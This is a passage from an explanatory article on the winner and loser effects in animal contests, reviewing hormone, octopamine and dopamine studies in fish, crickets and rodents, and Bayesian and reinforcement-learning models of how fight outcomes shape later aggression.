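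In other fish, androgens rise in winners and losers alike. Taves and colleagues (2009) cite an experiment on *Neolamprologus pulcher* in which both had equally high androgens immediately after a contest. In the same cichlid, Lerena and colleagues found that an hour after fighting, winners tended to win again and losers to lose again. The initial rise in androgens therefore cannot explain the difference by itself. Their levels might diverge later, or the same rise might affect winners and losers differently.

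### Gaining from a fight that nobody won

Dijkstra and colleagues asked whether an animal has to win at all. They began with 40 pairs of equal-sized male *Pundamilia*, a cichlid from Lake Victoria. One male in each pair, chosen at random, spent 15 minutes facing a mirror, while the other faced a sheet of black glass. The two fought each other immediately afterwards.

The males that had fought their reflections won 18 of 25 fights, or 72%, which is more than chance would normally produce (p = 0.04). This count excludes eight fights that had no winner and seven other pairs in which the male had ignored his reflection. In a separate group, males that faced a mirror had more testosterone and 11-ketotestosterone in their blood than males that faced black glass. Dijkstra and colleagues conclude that fighting raised the males' androgens and their chance of winning, even though the males had not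 beaten anyone.

Leaving out the males that ignored the mirror weakens the case, because it undoes some of the random assignment. A male that attacks his reflection may be more aggressive to begin with, and the researchers had no way to remove equally timid males from the control group. They reply that the seven excluded males did about as well as their opponents, winning three fights and losing four, but seven fights is a very small sample. With those fights included, the mirror group won 21 of 32, or 66%, and chance alone would give a result at least that lopsided about 11% of the time.

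The hormone results also conflict with those from tilapia, whose androgens did not rise after a mirror fight. The species may differ, but the methods also differed. The tilapia researchers measured androgens in urine, so their results depended on when each fish urinated, whereas Dijkstra and colleagues measured them in blood. Dijkstra's fish also fought again within moments of leaving the mirror, so they may still have been aroused from the first fight. Dijkstra and colleagues suggest that a longer-lasting winner effect may require a real win.

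### Octopamine in crickets

In crickets, the winner effect seems to depend on octopamine, the insect counterpart of noradrenaline. In *Winning Fights Induces Hyperaggression via the Action of the Biogenic Amine Octopamine*, Rillich and Stevenson (2011) ran knockout tournaments of the kind described earlier. With five minutes between rounds, median fight length rose from 6 seconds in the first round to 11 in the third, and almost all third-round fights reached the most violent level. With 20 minutes between rounds, there was no significant increase.

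Something about the recent fights had made the crickets more aggressive, and it wore off within 20 minutes. If the crickets left in the third round had simply been the most persistent ones, they should have fought just as hard after the longer interval.

Before other tournaments, Rillich and Stevenson injected the crickets with drugs that block particular signalling chemicals.

| Drug treatment | Median fight, first round | Median fight, third round |
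|---|---|---|
| Injection without a drug | 7.5 seconds | 13.5 seconds |
| Dopamine blocked | 3 seconds | 14 seconds |
| Tyramine blocked | 3 seconds | 13 seconds |
| Octopamine blocked | 4 seconds | 5 seconds |

Only the octopamine blocker prevented the escalation. First fights were short in these crickets, but they were at least as short in crickets with dopamine or tyramine blocked, whose later fights still became much longer. This suggests that the octopamine blocker did not prevent escalation simply by making crickets less aggressive in general. These tournaments measured escalation rather than winning. In separate fights without drugs, previous winners beat inexperienced crickets in 73% of 49 contests, but Rillich and Stevenson did not test whether blocking octopamine removed that advantage.

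The experimenters also tested winning and fighting separately. Some crickets twice met a previously beaten rival that fled without a fight. Others fought twice, but the experimenters stopped each fight after four seconds, before either cricket had won. Both groups later had fights that lasted more than twice as long as those between inexperienced crickets, but only the crickets whose rivals had fled also fought significantly more violently. Physical effort and an opponent's retreat can each make a cricket more aggressive, much as testosterone and winning each helped the mice.

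Octopamine in a cricket's blood rises about fivefold after a fight, whether the cricket has won or lost. Stevenson and Rillich (2012), in *The Decision to Fight or Flee*, doubt that this rise affects aggression directly, because the concentration in the blood is too low for octopamine to enter the brain. They also report that flying and occupying a shelter make crickets more aggressive, and that blocking octopamine prevents both effects. Losers usually avoid other males for hours, but will fight again within 15 minutes if an experimenter makes them fly. Octopamine thus appears to promote aggression after several kinds of experience, including winning.

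### Similar behaviour, different chemistry

Crickets do not seem to have a close equivalent of the vertebrate system. Some biologists have proposed that juvenile hormone does in insects what testosterone does in vertebrates, but Rillich and Stevenson note that neither removing the glands that produce it nor supplying more of it affects aggression in crickets. Even octopamine does not have the same role in all invertebrates. *Aminergic Control of Social Status in Crayfish Agonistic Encounters* reports that inexperienced crayfish tended to lose after injections of octopamine, as if they had already been beaten, and tended to win after injections of serotonin. In fish, however, serotonin is a suspected cause of the loser effect.

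A rise in androgens is therefore one way to produce a winner effect, and some animals show the effect without it. In tilapia and two species of mice, experiments that manipulated androgens also changed who won, which is good evidence that the hormones are a cause. But a result from one species is a poor guide to the chemistry of another, and the tilapia losers show that it may not even explain the loser effect in the same species.

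The differences in chemistry have two possible explanations. The winner effect may have evolved several times because animals benefit from letting recent results guide the next fight, with each group using whatever signals already controlled its aggression. Or the animals may share an older process, such as learning from reward, that uses different chemicals in different groups. Stevenson and Rillich favour reward as the common factor in crickets, since octopamine is involved in reward learning in insects and neither winning without a fight nor sitting in a shelter takes much effort. Blocking a chemical can show that an animal needs it for the winner effect, but not whether the animal has learned that fighting brings rewards, come to think itself stronger, or merely become more aroused.

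## Is winning a reward that changes the brain?

Researchers call something a reward if an animal will work to get it, or will return to a place where the animal has had it before. This lets them test whether fighting is rewarding without knowing how the animal feels. For example, they can test whether a mouse will press a lever to reach an opponent, or let a rat fight on one side of a box and later see which side it prefers.

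### Working for a fight

In *Attack Repertoires in Outbred Male CD1-Mice Are Associated with Nucleus Accumbens Neuroligin-2*, Goodwin, Anumolu and colleagues (2026) trained male mice to press a lever that let a younger, weaker male into the chamber. All the trained mice had already attacked an intruder in a screening test. Each had 12 two-minute trials a day for a week, and over that time the mice pressed more often and more quickly, as they would for food. This is clear evidence that they sought contests, because they met an opponent only if they pressed the lever.

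A second group of mice met intruders about as often but did not have to press a lever first. The two groups attacked on a similar share of trials, for a similar length of time, and bit the same parts of the body. But their brain activity differed, and a machine-learning analysis found some differences in how they moved.

Lever pressing also doesn't show that the attack is the reward. Lee, Venniro and colleagues (2024), in *Operant social self-administration in male CD1 mice*, found that males of the same strain will press a lever to spend a minute with a cagemate behind wire mesh, with little chance to fight. They kept pressing when each visit took six presses, and they pressed much more than mice whose lever opened a door to an empty chamber. The groups had only eight and five mice, and a familiar cagemate is very different from a strange male. Still, an aggressive mouse that lives alone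 might press the lever for company and then attack the mouse it meets.

Russo, Aubry and colleagues (2023), in *A critical role for cortical amygdala circuitry in shaping social encounters*, separated seeking an opponent from attacking it. When they silenced certain cells in the cortical amygdala, a brain region that handles smells, male mice pressed a lever for access to an intruder just as often, but attacked on far fewer of the trials they had earned. The mice also worked as hard as before when each new intruder required more presses than the last. Meeting another male may be rewarding even without an attack. Or the mice may have kept pressing because they had learned to, and would have lost interest in a longer test.

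### Returning to the place of a win

In *An appetite for aggressive behavior?*, Börchers, Carl and colleagues (2023) tested whether rats prefer a place where they have won. They divided a box into two halves with different visual cues and recorded which half each rat liked less. On each of the next four days, the rat spent ten minutes in that half with an unfamiliar rat of its own sex that was about 30% lighter, and ten minutes alone in the other half. When the rats could move freely again, both males and females spent more time than before in the half where they had met the lighter rats.

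Some of that change could be a statistical artefact. A rat that happened to avoid one half of the box on the first day would probably spend more time there on another day, even if nothing had happened in between. A second experiment makes this an unlikely explanation for the whole change. After the same training, some rats received saline before the final test and others a drug that blocks the D1 receptor, one of the proteins through which the signalling chemical dopamine acts. The rats given saline preferred the half where they had fought, but those given the drug did not. The artefact should have appeared in both groups. The result was clear in females and in the two sexes combined, but the key comparison was not quite statistically significant in males alone.

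The rats received the drug after their training had ended, so the experiment shows that they needed dopamine to act on the preference, but not whether they needed it to learn the preference.

Börchers and colleagues also found signs of greater dopamine use in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, in rats that had just won. However, they compared these winners with rats that had been alone, so the difference could have come from being with another rat or fighting rather than from winning.

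The rat results suggest that aggression can be rewarding for females, which researchers had often doubted. In an earlier study, male mice came to prefer the place where they had fought, but female mice did not. Börchers and colleagues point out that the female mice faced opponents of their own age, so they may have been less likely to win. Female hamsters resemble the rats. *Aggression Results in the Phosphorylation of ERK1/2 in the Nucleus Accumbens* reports that they spend more time in places where they have fought, and that experienced females attack sooner.

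### Attacking, winning or rank?

In most of these experiments the opponent was smaller or submissive, so an attack nearly always led to a win. The results can't show which of the two the animals found rewarding. Researchers could test this by offering mice one lever that brings an opponent that flees at once and another that brings an opponent that never gives in. Rillich and Stevenson's cricket experiments came close to this, since some crickets won without fighting and others fought without winning. But the experiments measured how aggressive the crickets became, not whether they would work for either experience.

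There is better evidence that company is not the whole reward. Male mice that attack intruders come to prefer the place where they met the intruders, while males that do not attack come to avoid it. Both groups had company, so the aggressive males must be getting something else from the encounter, unless the other males avoid the place because unfamiliar males frighten them.

None of these tests provides evidence of a status motive. A mouse that lives alone has no hierarchy to climb, and the intruder is gone within minutes, so the winner gains no lasting rank. To show that rank is rewarding in itself, an experimenter would need to find that animals work harder for a victory that raises their rank, even when higher rank brings no extra food, space or mates.

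### Dopamine matters most to beginners

Dopamine helps animals learn from rewards and motivates them to seek more. Much of it comes from cells in the ventral tegmental area. In January 2025, Bing Dai, Dayu Lin and colleagues published a study in *Nature* on how these cells affect aggression in mice. *Dopamine modulation of aggression* (Dai and Lin, 2025) reviews the results together with earlier work, and NYU Langone Health's *Findings May Shed Light on Waning Effectiveness of Antipsychotic Drugs* gives further details.

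The researchers compared novice males, which had less than three days of fighting experience, with experts, which had more than eight. The table also includes an earlier experiment by Kudryavtseva and colleagues with haloperidol, an antipsychotic drug that blocks another dopamine receptor, D2. The experienced mice in that experiment had won 20 daily fights.

| What the researchers did | Inexperienced males | Experienced males |
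|---|---|---|
| Made the dopamine cells more active | Attacked for twice as long | No change |
| Silenced the dopamine cells | Did not attack | No change |
| Stopped the cells from making dopamine | Never attacked consistently in eight days of tests | Stayed highly aggressive |
| Gave haloperidol | Attacked later and for less time | No significant change |

The experts may already have been as aggressive as they could be, which would explain why extra dopamine had no effect on them but not why they kept attacking when the researchers took dopamine away. Their continued attacks also make it less likely that the novices stopped attacking merely because they could not move properly, since the same treatment should have slowed the experts too.

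Much of dopamine's effect seems to depend on the lateral septum, which helps control aggression. In a male mouse with no fighting experience, cells in the upper part of the septum inhibit one another, which keeps signals from the hippocampus from reaching the regions that produce an attack. Dopamine weakens this inhibition by acting on D2 receptors, so the signals can get through. As the mouse gains fighting experience, the inhibition weakens by itself, and the signals depend little on dopamine. NYU Langone Health reports that dopamine release in the septum is greatest on the day a mouse first attacks and declines with experience.

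*Dopamine promotes aggression in mice* (Mahadevia, Saha and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study from another laboratory, reported evidence for this pathway: dopamine cells projecting from the ventral tegmental area to the lateral septum promote aggression. According to Dai and Lin, stimulating dopamine cells in a neighbouring region had no such effect.

Dopamine does not seem to have the same role in female mice. Activating the dopamine cells had little effect on how much mothers attacked intruders, or even reduced it. When Börchers and colleagues blocked dopamine in female rats, however, the rats lost their preference for the place where they had won. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the mouse experiments measured attacks, while the rat experiment measured whether the animals returned to a place. The mice were also mothers, which attack to protect their young, while the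 rats had never had young. A female could need dopamine to seek out a fight but not to defend her litter.

### Does fighting become a habit?

The change from novice to expert resembles forming a habit. An animal may first press a lever because it wants food, but after enough practice it may keep pressing even when it is full. Similarly, male mice need dopamine to become aggressive, but with enough practice they attack without it.

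The resemblance to a habit has limits. Researchers usually test for a habit by making the reward worthless and seeing whether the animal carries on. Here, that would mean testing whether expert mice keep attacking when winning no longer brings them anything. Removing dopamine doesn't test this, because an expert might still care about winning and rely on other brain signals to pursue it.

Male mice also do not have to learn how to bite, as they would an arbitrary action such as pressing a lever. Dopamine in the septum appears to make an innate behaviour easier to trigger, possibly without the mouse learning that attacks bring rewards.

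Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens is a better candidate for a reward signal. It rises in the core of this region when a mouse attacks and wins, and falls when the mouse is attacked and loses. Willmore and colleagues stimulated dopamine release there while mice were losing fights, and the mice became more likely to fight back. The timing of the stimulation made no difference, although it should have worked best just as the mouse fought back if dopamine were reinforcing that action. Dai and Lin take this as evidence that dopamine in this region does not reinforce individual actions from moment to moment. It may instead affect how a mouse responds to an opponent more generally.

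### Stronger connections in the hypothalamus

Repeated victories also change the ventromedial hypothalamus, a brain region that can trigger attacks. Caltech's *How Aggression Leads to More Aggression* describes a 2020 study by Stefanos Stagkourakis, David Anderson and colleagues. After several wins, male mice attacked faster and for longer, and ignored their opponents' signals of submission. The synapses carrying signals into the hypothalamus from a region near the amygdala had strengthened through a process called long-term potentiation. The receiving cells had also grown more dendritic spines, the tiny protrusions that receive signals from other cells.

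The researchers then gave other mice the same fighting experience but prevented the synapses from strengthening. These mice did not become more aggressive, which is good evidence that the stronger synapses help cause the escalation.

Lin's laboratory at New York University had been looking for the same changes but at first could not find one of them. Its later study, published in *Cell* in 2024, suggests the changes depend on how many times a mouse has won. The Transmitter's *Synaptic changes shape winning mice into bullies* reports that the researchers examined males after 1, 5 and 10 days of wins. After one day, cells in the hypothalamus already had more spines than those of inexperienced mice. After five days they still had more, and the incoming connections from the posterior amygdala were stronger, as in the Caltech study. Spontaneous signalling between the cells had also increased.

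By the tenth day, the number of spines and spontaneous signalling had returned to normal. But more of the spines were mushroom-shaped, with a large surface that can hold more receptors for incoming signals. Lin suggests these spines preserve the stronger connections in a more stable form. Researchers who looked only at ten-day winners could therefore miss the earlier changes.

To test whether the early changes led to the later ones, the researchers used light to activate the amygdala and hypothalamus cells together, imitating what happens after a win. The connections became stronger, the cells temporarily grew more spines, and the mice became more aggressive. When they inactivated this circuit, winning no longer produced the usual changes, including the mushroom-shaped spines.

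The comparison between one-day and ten-day winners is open to selection bias. NYU's *Artificial Triggering of the Plasticity Cascade in VMHvl Cells Enhances Aggression* reports that the final analysis included only mice that attacked and won consistently. Ten-day winners had to do this on ten days, but one-day winners only once, so the ten-day winners may have been more aggressive from the start. Selection cannot explain why activating the circuit with light made mice more aggressive.

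The opponents in the daily tests were males chosen because they were not aggressive. The results therefore show how winning leads to escalation, but they give little indication of whether the mice would have beaten an evenly matched opponent.

### From familiar opponents to strangers

After ten days of wins, the mice attacked unfamiliar opponents even faster than familiar ones, and they were still aggressive after a week alone. Mice with fewer wins did not show this pattern. Lin suggests that it makes sense for aggression to become a lasting trait only after many victories, because a single win might be luck but a long run of wins is good evidence of fighting ability.

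The week alone makes the test stricter, but it also makes the result harder to interpret, because isolation itself tends to make male mice more aggressive. Lee and colleagues found this when they compared isolated males with males housed in groups. But isolation can't be the whole explanation, because the mice with fewer wins also spent a week alone and became less combative.

Another possible explanation for faster attacks on strangers is that mice are generally more aggressive towards animals they don't know. In *Modulation of aggression by social novelty recognition memory*, Villegas and Siegelbaum (2025) gave male mice either the same intruder every day for five days or a new one each day. They analysed only the roughly 40% of males that attacked on the first or second day. Males that met a new intruder each day became steadily more aggressive, while those that met the same one did not.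 When the researchers silenced part of the hippocampus involved in recognising other mice, attacks on new intruders fell but attacks on familiar ones did not.

A mouse with ten days of wins may therefore attack a stranger quickly partly because the opponent is new. But novelty alone can't explain why the mice in this experiment grew more aggressive from one stranger to the next, because the fifth stranger was as new to them as the first. Something from the earlier encounters must have carried over to new opponents. Villegas and Siegelbaum attribute this carry-over to the experience of winning, and suggest that growing familiarity cancels the effect when the opponent stays the same.

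The two laboratories' results differ on timing. Villegas and Siegelbaum's mice responded differently to new and familiar opponents within five days, whereas Lin's team saw the difference only in mice that had won for ten days. Villegas and Siegelbaum compared groups of only eight and nine mice, and the two laboratories used different procedures, so it is hard to say how many wins a mouse needs before its aggression extends to strangers.

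### Does testosterone strengthen the synapses?

The findings of the Caltech and New York studies on testosterone seem to conflict. About a quarter of the genetically identical males in the Caltech study never attacked, and fighting experience did not make them more aggressive. These males had less testosterone on average than the others. When the researchers gave them more, they became aggressive and the synapses between the amygdala and hypothalamus grew stronger. Lin's team strengthened these connections artificially, and the mice became more aggressive without any rise in testosterone. The Transmitter presents this as a problem for the challenge hypothesis.

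Both results could be right if testosterone helps the synapses to strengthen but stronger synapses do not raise testosterone. Lin's team also bypassed the normal effects of a victory by activating the cells with light, so the absence of a hormone rise doesn't show that real wins have no effect on testosterone. The Caltech result doesn't show that mice need a burst of testosterone after each win, since the extra hormone may only have corrected a low everyday level. The castrated California mice described earlier, which had a steady supply of testosterone, gained some advantage from winning without any burst.

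Lin suspects that testosterone is more important for other behaviour, such as exploring unfamiliar or dangerous places. Wild California mice seemed to range beyond their territories after testosterone injections, which would fit this idea.

### Making a mouse win

Most of these experiments gave mice victories by choosing weak opponents. In *History of winning remodels thalamo-PFC circuit to reinforce social dominance* (2017), Zhou, Zhu and colleagues instead made mice win by changing their brain activity. They used the tube test, in which two mice enter a narrow tube from opposite ends and the one that backs out loses. The contest depends more on pushing and holding ground than on biting, so it measures dominance without a full fight.

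The researchers found cells in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain, that became active when a mouse made an effort in the tube. Activating this region made a mouse win immediately, and inhibiting it made a mouse lose. Mice that won more than six times this way kept their new rank without further stimulation.

Zhou and colleagues traced the lasting change to connections from the mediodorsal thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, to the prefrontal cortex. Strengthening or weakening these connections produced lasting changes in rank. The same circuit allowed dominance in one kind of contest to carry over to another.

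This design avoids one problem with self-selected winners, because the stimulation caused the victories. But the mice competed for rank with their cagemates, and former superiors may have learned to give way after losing several times. The thalamus experiments help address this, because they changed rank by altering the connections directly. Repeated stimulation might also have strengthened the circuit without any wins. Giving other mice the same stimulation without an opponent would separate the effect of winning from that of the stimulation.

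The prefrontal result also suggests that the winner effect involves more than a change in aggression. A mouse can win in the tube by trying harder or refusing to retreat. This could help explain why some of the California mice won more often without fighting harder.

### Three weeks of victories

Natalia Kudryavtseva's group in Russia has studied much longer winning streaks, in which male mice win fights every day for about three weeks. *Neurotransmitter Genes in the Nucleus Accumbens* reports that after 20 days the winners are more impulsive, aggressive and active, have trouble recognising other mice, and repeat movements without clear purpose. After two weeks without fights, they are more aggressive than before the break.

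The group has also found physical changes in the brain. *Altered Hippocampal Neurogenesis and Amygdalar Neuronal Activity in Adult Mice* describes experiments on four lines of mice, in which 21 days of winning increased the production of new neurons in the hippocampus. The increase was still present after two weeks without fights.

The researchers describe these mice as having a behavioural disorder, which suggests that a very long winning streak can do more than make an animal confident. Yet there is limited evidence that winning itself causes the disorder. The group's usual method relies on self-selection. The mice also fight every day for weeks, which makes the effects of winning hard to separate from those of fighting. Isolation could also cause the rise in aggression after the break, so a fair comparison would need mice that spent the same two weeks without fights but had not won before.

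Comparisons with psychiatric conditions need even more caution. A mouse that repeats movements or fails to recognise another mouse resembles some human patients in that respect, but does not necessarily have the same disorder. Three weeks of guaranteed victories is also unusual, because in nature a mouse would lose to some of its opponents.

### Stronger synapses without a reward

Synapses can strengthen simply because the cells they connect are repeatedly active together. Lin's team made mice more aggressive by activating two brain regions at the same time, even though the mice won no fights during the stimulation. Practice at fighting might therefore make later attacks easier, whether or not the animal found it rewarding.

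Unpleasant experiences can have a similar effect. *Potentiation of divergent medial amygdala pathways* reports that an earlier attack makes mice more aggressive by activating part of the medial amygdala, and that interfering with synapses in this system prevents traumatic stress from increasing aggression. Stress is not a reward, so the involvement of these synapses in increased aggression can't by itself show that the animal has learned from a reward.

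Researchers can also change aggression without changing how rewarding it appears to be. Dai and Lin describe an experiment on ΔFosB, a gene-regulating protein that builds up in some cells of the nucleus accumbens after repeated fights. Altering its level in these cells changed how aggressive male mice were, but not their preference for the place where they had fought. Golden and colleagues, however, found that silencing cells of the same type made mice press a lever less often for the chance to attack.

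The hypothalamus takes part in learning to seek fights. Hashikawa, Hashikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression*, report that as mice learn that poking their nose into a hole will bring an opponent, cells active during attacks also begin to respond before an attack. This links the attack circuit to reward-seeking more directly than a stronger synapse does, though the cells could be responding to the expected opponent without making its arrival rewarding.

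The most direct evidence that reward signals contribute to the winner effect comes from California mice. In *Postcontest blockade of dopamine receptors inhibits development of the winner effect*, Becker and Marler (2015) blocked dopamine receptors after the mice had fought, which hindered the winner effect. The drug came too late to change the fights, so practice alone is a poor explanation for the result. But dopamine may help the brain store many kinds of experience, so the mice may have needed it to remember the fight rather than to find the victory rewarding.

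## Does a winner learn that it is strong, or that fighting pays?

A victory is evidence both that an animal can beat rivals and that fighting brings rewards. The winner may raise its estimate of its own strength and so expect to win more often. Reinforcement can also make it more likely to fight, which requires no such estimate. Alternatively, the winner may learn nothing, and rivals may detect that it won recently and yield to it.

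Stronger synapses could store either lesson, so the brain changes described in the previous section do not show which one a winner learns. But the two explanations predict different behaviour, and the differences are easiest to see with numbers.

### Updating a belief about strength

Bayes' rule gives how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Suppose that strong animals win 70% of their fights and weak ones win 30%, and that an animal starts out thinking it is equally likely to be strong or weak. After a fight, its new estimate of the chance that it is strong should be the old chance multiplied by the chance that a strong animal would get that result, divided by the overall chance of the result.

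| Record | Calculation | Chance of being strong |
|---|---|---|
| No fights | | 0.50 |
| One win | 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3) | 0.70 |
| Two wins | 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) | 0.845 |
| Three wins | 0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027) | 0.93 |
| A win and a loss | 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.21) | 0.50 |

These figures match the earlier example of the 200 animals, where 49 of the 58 two-time winners were strong. Here the animal uses its own fight results to judge whether it is probably strong or weak.

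Each win multiplies the animal's estimated odds of being strong by 7/3, and each loss divides them by the same amount. The order of the results therefore makes no difference, and each win in a row adds less to the animal's belief that it is strong than the one before. This belief does not win fights by itself, so for self-assessment to produce a winner effect, the animal must also fight more readily or persist longer when it thinks it is strong.

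In *Learning your own strength*, Fawcett and Johnstone (2010) built this kind of belief into a model of how fighting evolves. Every individual is either strong or weak and does not know which. When two meet, each plays Hawk (prepared to fight) or Dove (not prepared to fight). In the appendix, *Finding the ESS*, they use the same form of Bayes' rule as above to calculate the chance that an animal is strong from how many of its past fights it has won. They then work out which choice gives the animal the most future reproductive success.

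The 70% and 30% in the example follow from their formulas if half the opponents willing to fight are strong and a weak animal beats a strong one 10% of the time. If 80% of willing opponents are strong, a single win raises the animal's belief that it is strong from 0.50 to 0.76, while a loss lowers it only to 0.34. A win is then more informative than a loss, because the animal has probably beaten a strong rival.

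A loss may change behaviour more than a win does. In Fawcett and Johnstone's model, young animals are very aggressive because an animal that finds out early that it is strong can benefit for the rest of its life. They already fight at almost every opportunity, so a win can hardly make them more aggressive, but a loss can make them much less so. *Winner–loser effects overrule aggressiveness during the early stages of contests between pigs* similarly reports that the outcomes of young pigs' first contests affected how likely they were to reduce their level of escalation in the next contest, but not how likely they were to increase it.

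### From estimate to effort to outcome

Real animals vary in strength by degrees, and they can choose how hard to fight. The model by Perkes and Laskowski allows for both. It gives each simulated animal a size from 1 to 100, which stands for everything that affects how well it fights, and repeats four steps.

1. **Estimate.** The animal starts with a poor estimate of its own size, with a typical error of 20 points. It can judge its opponent much better, with a typical error of about 3 points.
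2. **Effort.** It calculates its chance of winning from the two sizes, assuming that both sides will make a medium effort of 0.5. It then sets its own effort equal to that chance, so an animal that expects to win 70% of the time makes an effort of 0.7.
3. **Outcome.** Size counts for 70% of each animal's performance and effort for 30%. The animal with the lower performance wins with a probability of ½ × (lower performance / higher performance)^6.3. Two equal performances give each side an even chance, and an upset quickly becomes unlikely as the gap grows.
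4. **Update.** The animal now knows how big its opponent was and how hard it tried. For every size that it might itself be, it calculates how likely the result would have been, and it uses Bayes' rule to revise its estimate.

Suppose two animals of size 50 meet, and one has come to believe its size is 56. Its rival makes an effort of 0.50 and has a performance of 0.50 (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5). The confident animal thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, makes an effort of 0.70 and has a performance of 0.56. By the formula above, it wins about 76% of the time. The mistaken belief produces a large winner effect between equals, without any change in fighting ability or in the rival's behaviour.

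Perkes and Laskowski tested 1,000 simulated winners and losers by rigging their first contests, as an experimenter would. Winners tended to win again and losers to lose again. The effect disappeared only when the animals knew their own size perfectly from the start, because they then had nothing to learn from a fight.

That exception may help explain species with no winner effect. *Effects of age and experience on contest behavior in the burying beetle* reports that relative size predicted whether a male won his first contest, and that the result had no detectable influence on his second. Beetles that can judge their own size would behave this way, but so would beetles that learn nothing from a fight. The study may also have been too small to detect a modest effect.

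In the simple example, a win and a loss cancel out in either order, but in Perkes and Laskowski's model the latest result usually matters more. An animal that has just lost puts less effort into its next fight. If it wins anyway, that is stronger evidence that it is large than a win that took great effort. Similarly, a loss after a win is stronger evidence that it is small, because it lost despite trying hard. An animal that loses and then wins therefore ends up with a higher estimate of its own size than one that wins and then loses, which fits the finding in killifish that recent fights matter most.

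The model is less able to explain effects that fade between fights, because a simulated animal changes its estimate only when it fights. After 100 more contests, earlier winners still slightly overestimated their size on average, though an experiment with a moderate number of animals would rarely detect the difference. That could explain some reports of short-lived effects, but not the crickets whose escalation disappeared during a 20-minute rest. To account for the crickets, the model would have to include forgetting, or let animals allow for possible changes in strength since the last fight. Temporary arousal is a simpler explanation.

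### How to recognise Bayesian updating

Perkes and Laskowski compare Bayesian updating with a simpler rule they call linear updating. Under this rule, an animal raises its estimate of its own size after every win and lowers it after every loss. How much the estimate changes depends only on how close it already is to the highest or lowest possible size, not on the opponent or the number of earlier fights. The comparison gives two predictions.

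Under the certainty effect, a win should matter less to an experienced animal. To test this, the researchers gave simulated animals up to 50 earlier contests, alternating between wins over smaller opponents and losses to larger ones. This left the animals' average estimate about the same but made the Bayesian animals more certain of it. One further win then produced a smaller winner effect in experienced Bayesian animals than in inexperienced ones. In animals that used linear updating, the winner effect stayed strong.

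This prediction depends on the animal treating strength as a matter of degree. In the example with only strong and weak animals, 25 wins and 25 losses leave the animal's belief that it is strong at 0.50, and the next win raises it to 0.70, as it would in an animal with no experience. With a full range of sizes, the animal could learn from the same 50 fights that it is medium-sized, and it would then learn little from one more win.

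According to the discrepancy effect, a surprising win should have a larger effect than an expected one. A Bayesian animal of size 50 raises its estimate more after beating an opponent of size 60 than after beating one of size 40. With linear updating, the opponent's size makes no difference.

Both tests are better at ruling out Bayesian updating than at confirming it. If an animal's winner effect does not shrink with experience, or does not depend on the opponent, the animal is probably not updating in this way. But linear updating can produce what looks like the certainty effect if the earlier opponents are of random size, and a slightly more complex rule that accounts for the opponent would also produce a discrepancy effect.

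*Prior contest experience exerts a long-term influence*, Lan and Hsu's killifish study, reports that a new win had a larger effect on fish that had lost a month earlier than on fish that had won, as expected if the win surprised the earlier losers. But a new loss also had a larger effect on the earlier losers, when it should have surprised the earlier winners more. A simple account based on surprise therefore explains only the effect of the new win.

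### Updating a tendency to fight

Reinforcement can produce similar behaviour in an animal with no idea of its own strength. Suppose the animal has a tendency to fight, which can be any number, and that the logistic formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−tendency)) turns it into a chance of fighting, p. A tendency of zero gives an even chance. Each time the animal fights, its tendency changes by

step size × (reward − expected reward) × (1 − p).

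The middle part is the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. The last part makes each change smaller as fighting becomes more likely. With a step size of 1, a reward of 1 for each win and an expected reward that stays at 0, two wins have the following effect.

| | Change in tendency | New tendency | Chance of fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 0.50 |
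| First win | 1 × (1 − 0) × (1 − 0.50) = 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Second win | 1 × (1 − 0) × (1 − 0.62) = 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.71 |

The 0.71 here is a chance of fighting, so it cannot be compared directly with the 0.845 in the Bayesian example, which was a belief about strength. By itself, a higher chance of fighting is contest-seeking rather than a winner effect. It leads to more victories only if it also makes the animal attack first or persist longer, or if some rivals give way to an animal that is ready to fight.

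A real learner would also come to expect the reward. Suppose the expected reward moves halfway towards the latest reward after each fight. The expected reward is then 0.5 after the first win, so the second win is only half as surprising and raises the chance of fighting to 0.67 rather than 0.71. Once the animal fully expects the reward, the prediction error is zero and learning stops, but the animal keeps fighting as often as it did at that point.

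The order of results matters under this rule too. If losing brings a reward of 0, an animal that wins and then loses gets less than it expected from the second fight, and its chance of fighting falls from 0.62 to 0.58. An animal that loses first expected nothing, so the loss changes nothing, and a win afterwards raises its chance of fighting to 0.62. A stronger effect of recent fights therefore doesn't favour either explanation.

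### Leimar's model of learned dominance

In 2021, the biologist Olof Leimar published a model in which dominance hierarchies form through reinforcement learning. In *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution* (2022), Leimar and Bshary extended it to include injury and death.

In each round of a contest, an animal either acts aggressively or submits. It learns by a method called actor-critic learning. One part, the actor, sets the chance of acting aggressively, and the other, the critic, predicts the reward. The difference between the actual and predicted reward then changes both the actor and the critic. The example above is a simplified actor with a very simple critic.

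Acting aggressively is rewarding in itself, but if both animals are aggressive, each also incurs a penalty. The penalty is about 1 between equals and grows quickly when the opponent is stronger. If the reward is 0.9 and we ignore random variation, the animal gains or loses the following amounts in one round.

| Opponent | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|
| Submits | 0.90 |
| Fights back, weaker by one standard deviation | 0.90 − 0.61 = 0.29 |
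| Fights back, equally strong | 0.90 − 1.00 = −0.10 |
| Fights back, stronger by one standard deviation | 0.90 − 1.65 = −0.75 |

A strong animal thus learns that aggression is worthwhile, and a weak one learns that it is not. Neither explicitly estimates its own strength, but how readily each one fights comes to reflect its strength. In this model, a winner learning that it is strong is hard to tell apart from it learning that fighting is worthwhile, because fighting benefits only animals that are strong enough or whose rivals give way.

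The winner effect comes from generalisation. Part of what an animal learns from a fight applies only to that opponent, and the rest applies to every opponent. Without generalisation, a win would affect rematches but not fights with strangers, so there would be no winner effect in the strict sense. In Leimar and Bshary's simulations, the degree of generalisation is a genetic trait that evolves along with the learning rates and the reward for aggression. When they raised generalisation above its evolved level, the winner and loser effects grew.

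After the simulated animals had formed hierarchies, the researchers let each survivor recover from its injuries and then matched it with an inexperienced opponent of equal fighting ability. Top-ranked animals still tended to win and low-ranked ones to lose, so differences in ability cannot explain the result. The effect was noticeably stronger in the low-ranked animals. It was strongest when they could still reproduce without fighting for rank, because an animal that has learned to give up then avoids injuries and loses little.

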